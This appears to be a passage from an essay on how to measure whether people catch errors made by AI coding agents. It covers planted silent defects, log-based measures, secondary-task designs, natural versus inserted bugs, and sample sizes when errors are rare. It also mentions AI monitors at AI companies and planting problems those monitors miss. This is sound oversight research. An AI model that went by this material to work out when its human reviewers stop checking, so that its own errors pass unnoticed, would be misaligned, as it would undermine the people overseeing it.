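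Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects with a known outcome. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where it remained. These are times on task, not latencies, and participants must have spent part of the extra five minutes repairing and retesting the code after they found the defect. To separate the search from the repair, researchers would need to know when each participant first saw the faulty line and when they first recognised the problem.

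Dissanayake and colleagues did trace how far each person got.

| Stage reached | Silent defects, out of 71 |
|---|---|
| Did something beyond the required check | 65 |
| Tested a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26, plus 2 by other routes |

Most participants checked the agent's work, but many of their checks could not have found the defect. In 23 cases, they only reran the supplied example or asked the agent to review its own work. In five others, they had evidence of the defect but misread it. Their confidence was little help in identifying missed defects. Participants rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 on 34 of the 43 tasks where they left a silent defect in place.

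The researchers showed participants their results after the first three tasks. The share of silent defects fixed then rose from 28 to 51 per cent, and one participant said the feedback had suggested a trap. The 28 per cent figure is therefore the better estimate of how often unsuspecting users fix silent defects, though even in those first tasks some participants had just seen the agent fail visibly. People fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. Those 11 cases came from only six people, so they are weak evidence about how quickly vigilance fades, but they are still a good reason to keep visible failures well away from a planted silent one.

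Detectability varied even more. Participants fixed 75 per cent of the defects in one task and 8 per cent in another, a difference that the pilot study had not revealed. An average over such different defects is a poor measure of how much people relied on the agent.

### What usage logs can show

Coding tools already record when people accept a suggestion, edit it or run a test, so logs can supply far more data than planted errors. For *To Tab or Not to Tab*, Hutchison, Patel and colleagues (2026) built a code-completion tool that logged such actions by students and occasionally showed them questions to test whether they were paying attention. Students who more often accepted suggestions with the Tab key did worse on these questions, and those who spent longer on suggestions did better. These are correlations, and difficulty with programming might lead a student both to accept more suggestions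 and to answer fewer questions correctly.

The amount of activity in a log can be misleading. In the coding-agent experiment, typing speed and cursor movement did not distinguish people who fixed a silent defect from people who missed it, but the keyboard was idle for 62 per cent of the time on tasks where people fixed the defect and 43 per cent where they didn't. They may have been reading or thinking during the idle time. Outside a laboratory, an idle keyboard could also mean that the user has left the desk, so the log should record whether the code was on the screen and whether the user scrolled through it.

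Counting checks has a similar weakness. Participants in the same experiment did more than the required check on 92 per cent of silent-defect tasks in the first round and 91 per cent in the second, but they fixed nearly twice as many defects in the second round because they tested different things.

Logs from real work also leave out errors that nobody has discovered. Suppose staff at the waterworks correct 20 errors in AI-written assessments before accepting them, and another 10 are found over the following months. The staff seem to have caught 20 of 30 errors, or 67 per cent. Auditors then check 100 randomly chosen assessments from the 1,000 accepted and find four errors, which implies about 40 in all 1,000. By that estimate, the staff caught 20 of 60, or 33 per cent. Four errors are too few for a precise estimate, and the true total in the accepted assessments could plausibly be anywhere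 from about 10 to 100.

*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) proposes that AI companies log how long their staff take to review and fix a problem after an AI monitor correctly flags it. This time can show that reviewers have more alerts than they can handle. But timing starts with an alert, so it measures compliance and workload. To measure how much staff rely on the absence of an alert, a company would have to plant problems that the monitor doesn't flag.

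### Adding a secondary task

None of these experiments combined detection latency with a secondary task, though others may have, particularly in medicine, where clinicians review AI drafts between other duties. The combination would suit agents well, since people often turn to something else while an agent works. One person whom Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed before their experiment described scrolling through YouTube in the meantime.

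The secondary task has to run at the same time as the monitoring. If Ben first reviews the agent's code and then writes reports until the hour is up, how much he writes will mostly depend on how long he spent reviewing, which the log already shows. While the agent is running, however, he can write reports and glance at its activity log, much as he does with the pump gauge, and researchers can plant an error in that log.

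Playing a tone at random moments could serve the same purpose during the review itself. If Ben presses a pedal as soon as he hears it, a slow press suggests that his attention is occupied, and a quick press that he has attention to spare. A slow press can't show whether he is thinking about the code or something else, so it needs supporting evidence from his corrections or gaze.

Using the AI also takes attention. *Feeling Easier, Working Harder* (2026) reports that AI help with understanding code increased workload, regardless of the size of the code or the programmer's experience. It attributes this to people having to manage the AI while still having to understand the code. A drop in Ben's report output may therefore come from writing prompts and reading replies, even if he verifies nothing. Researchers can estimate the size of this effect with a group that uses the same agent but is truthfully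 guaranteed that its output is correct.

### Whether planted errors resemble real ones

Researchers can time planted errors precisely, but these errors may differ from the mistakes current models make. *When AI Is Wrong on Purpose* (Pădurean, Mahapatra and colleagues, 2026) offers a rare comparison of the two, from a programming course with 917 students. When a language model's code failed hidden tests, students received it unchanged. When it passed, a second step inserted a small bug, such as a loop that started one position too late. The researchers looked at the first faulty code in each session.

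| | Model's own bugs | Inserted bugs |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed at the first attempt | 51% | 90% |
| Students who edited the code themselves first | 45% | 68% |
| Median size of the edit, in characters | 24 | 4 |

Inserted bugs were easier to repair partly because they were added only to otherwise correct code. The model's own bugs often arose because a student had misdescribed the task in the prompt, so the two kinds of bug also involved different students and problems. Pădurean and colleagues therefore don't attribute the gap to the type of bug. The course had also warned students about mistakes, and failed tests revealed them, so the figures measure repair more than detection. Still, they suggest that an experiment with one-line bugs may underestimate how long people need to correct a model's natural errors.

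The mix of errors also matters. *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities* (2026) sorts the silent failures of code-repairing agents into omitted fixes, inadequate fixes and newly introduced problems. Changing one character in a correct program imitates only the last kind. *A Survey of Bugs in AI-Generated Code* (2025) classifies bugs more broadly and could help researchers choose a more varied set. But a list of error types doesn't show how often a particular model makes each one, and Litvak acknowledges that nobody knows how closely the 100 planted errors match those in real papers.

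A better source of errors is the model that participants would use. Researchers can run it on many tasks, have experts find its errors, and pair each faulty output with a corrected version of similar length. This takes more work than inserting bugs, and they have to repeat it as models change. The programming course used GPT-4o-mini in 2025, and Dissanayake and colleagues acknowledge that their controlled agent did not capture the abilities of current agents. Researchers should therefore report the model and the date. Planted errors can supplement the natural ones if a pilot shows that careful readers find both at similar rates.

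Participants who suspect a test may also behave differently from real users. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* warns that tests with planted problems plausibly overstate detection for this reason.

### When errors are rare

Natural errors are harder to study in better models because fewer users see one. If a model is wrong in 1 of 100 outputs and each user reviews 20 in a session, only 18 per cent of users will see an error (1 − 0.99²⁰). Estimating a detection rate of about 50 per cent to within 10 percentage points takes 96 people who have each seen an error, so the study would need about 530 participants. Planting more errors reduces that number but makes the session less like ordinary use. In the coding-agent experiment, four of each person's six tasks began with faulty code, which would make almost anyone suspicious.

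Planting one error near the end of each session is a reasonable compromise. A user who has seen 19 correct outputs can't tell whether the model fails once in 20 outputs or once in 100, so their response to the first error still reflects the habits they have formed. The study then needs 96 participants instead of 530, plus a comparison group.

That design gives very little information about individuals. With one wrong output, 19 correct ones and the same standard deviation of 20 seconds, the standard error of a person's difference in decision time is:

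20 × √(1/1 + 1/19) = 20.5 seconds

Even a user who took 65 seconds on the wrong output and averaged 41 on the others might have been slow by chance. Averaging over 96 people reduces the standard error to about 2 seconds if they all respond to wrong advice similarly. The experiment could then show that users as a group slowed down when the model was wrong, but not which of them had been checking.
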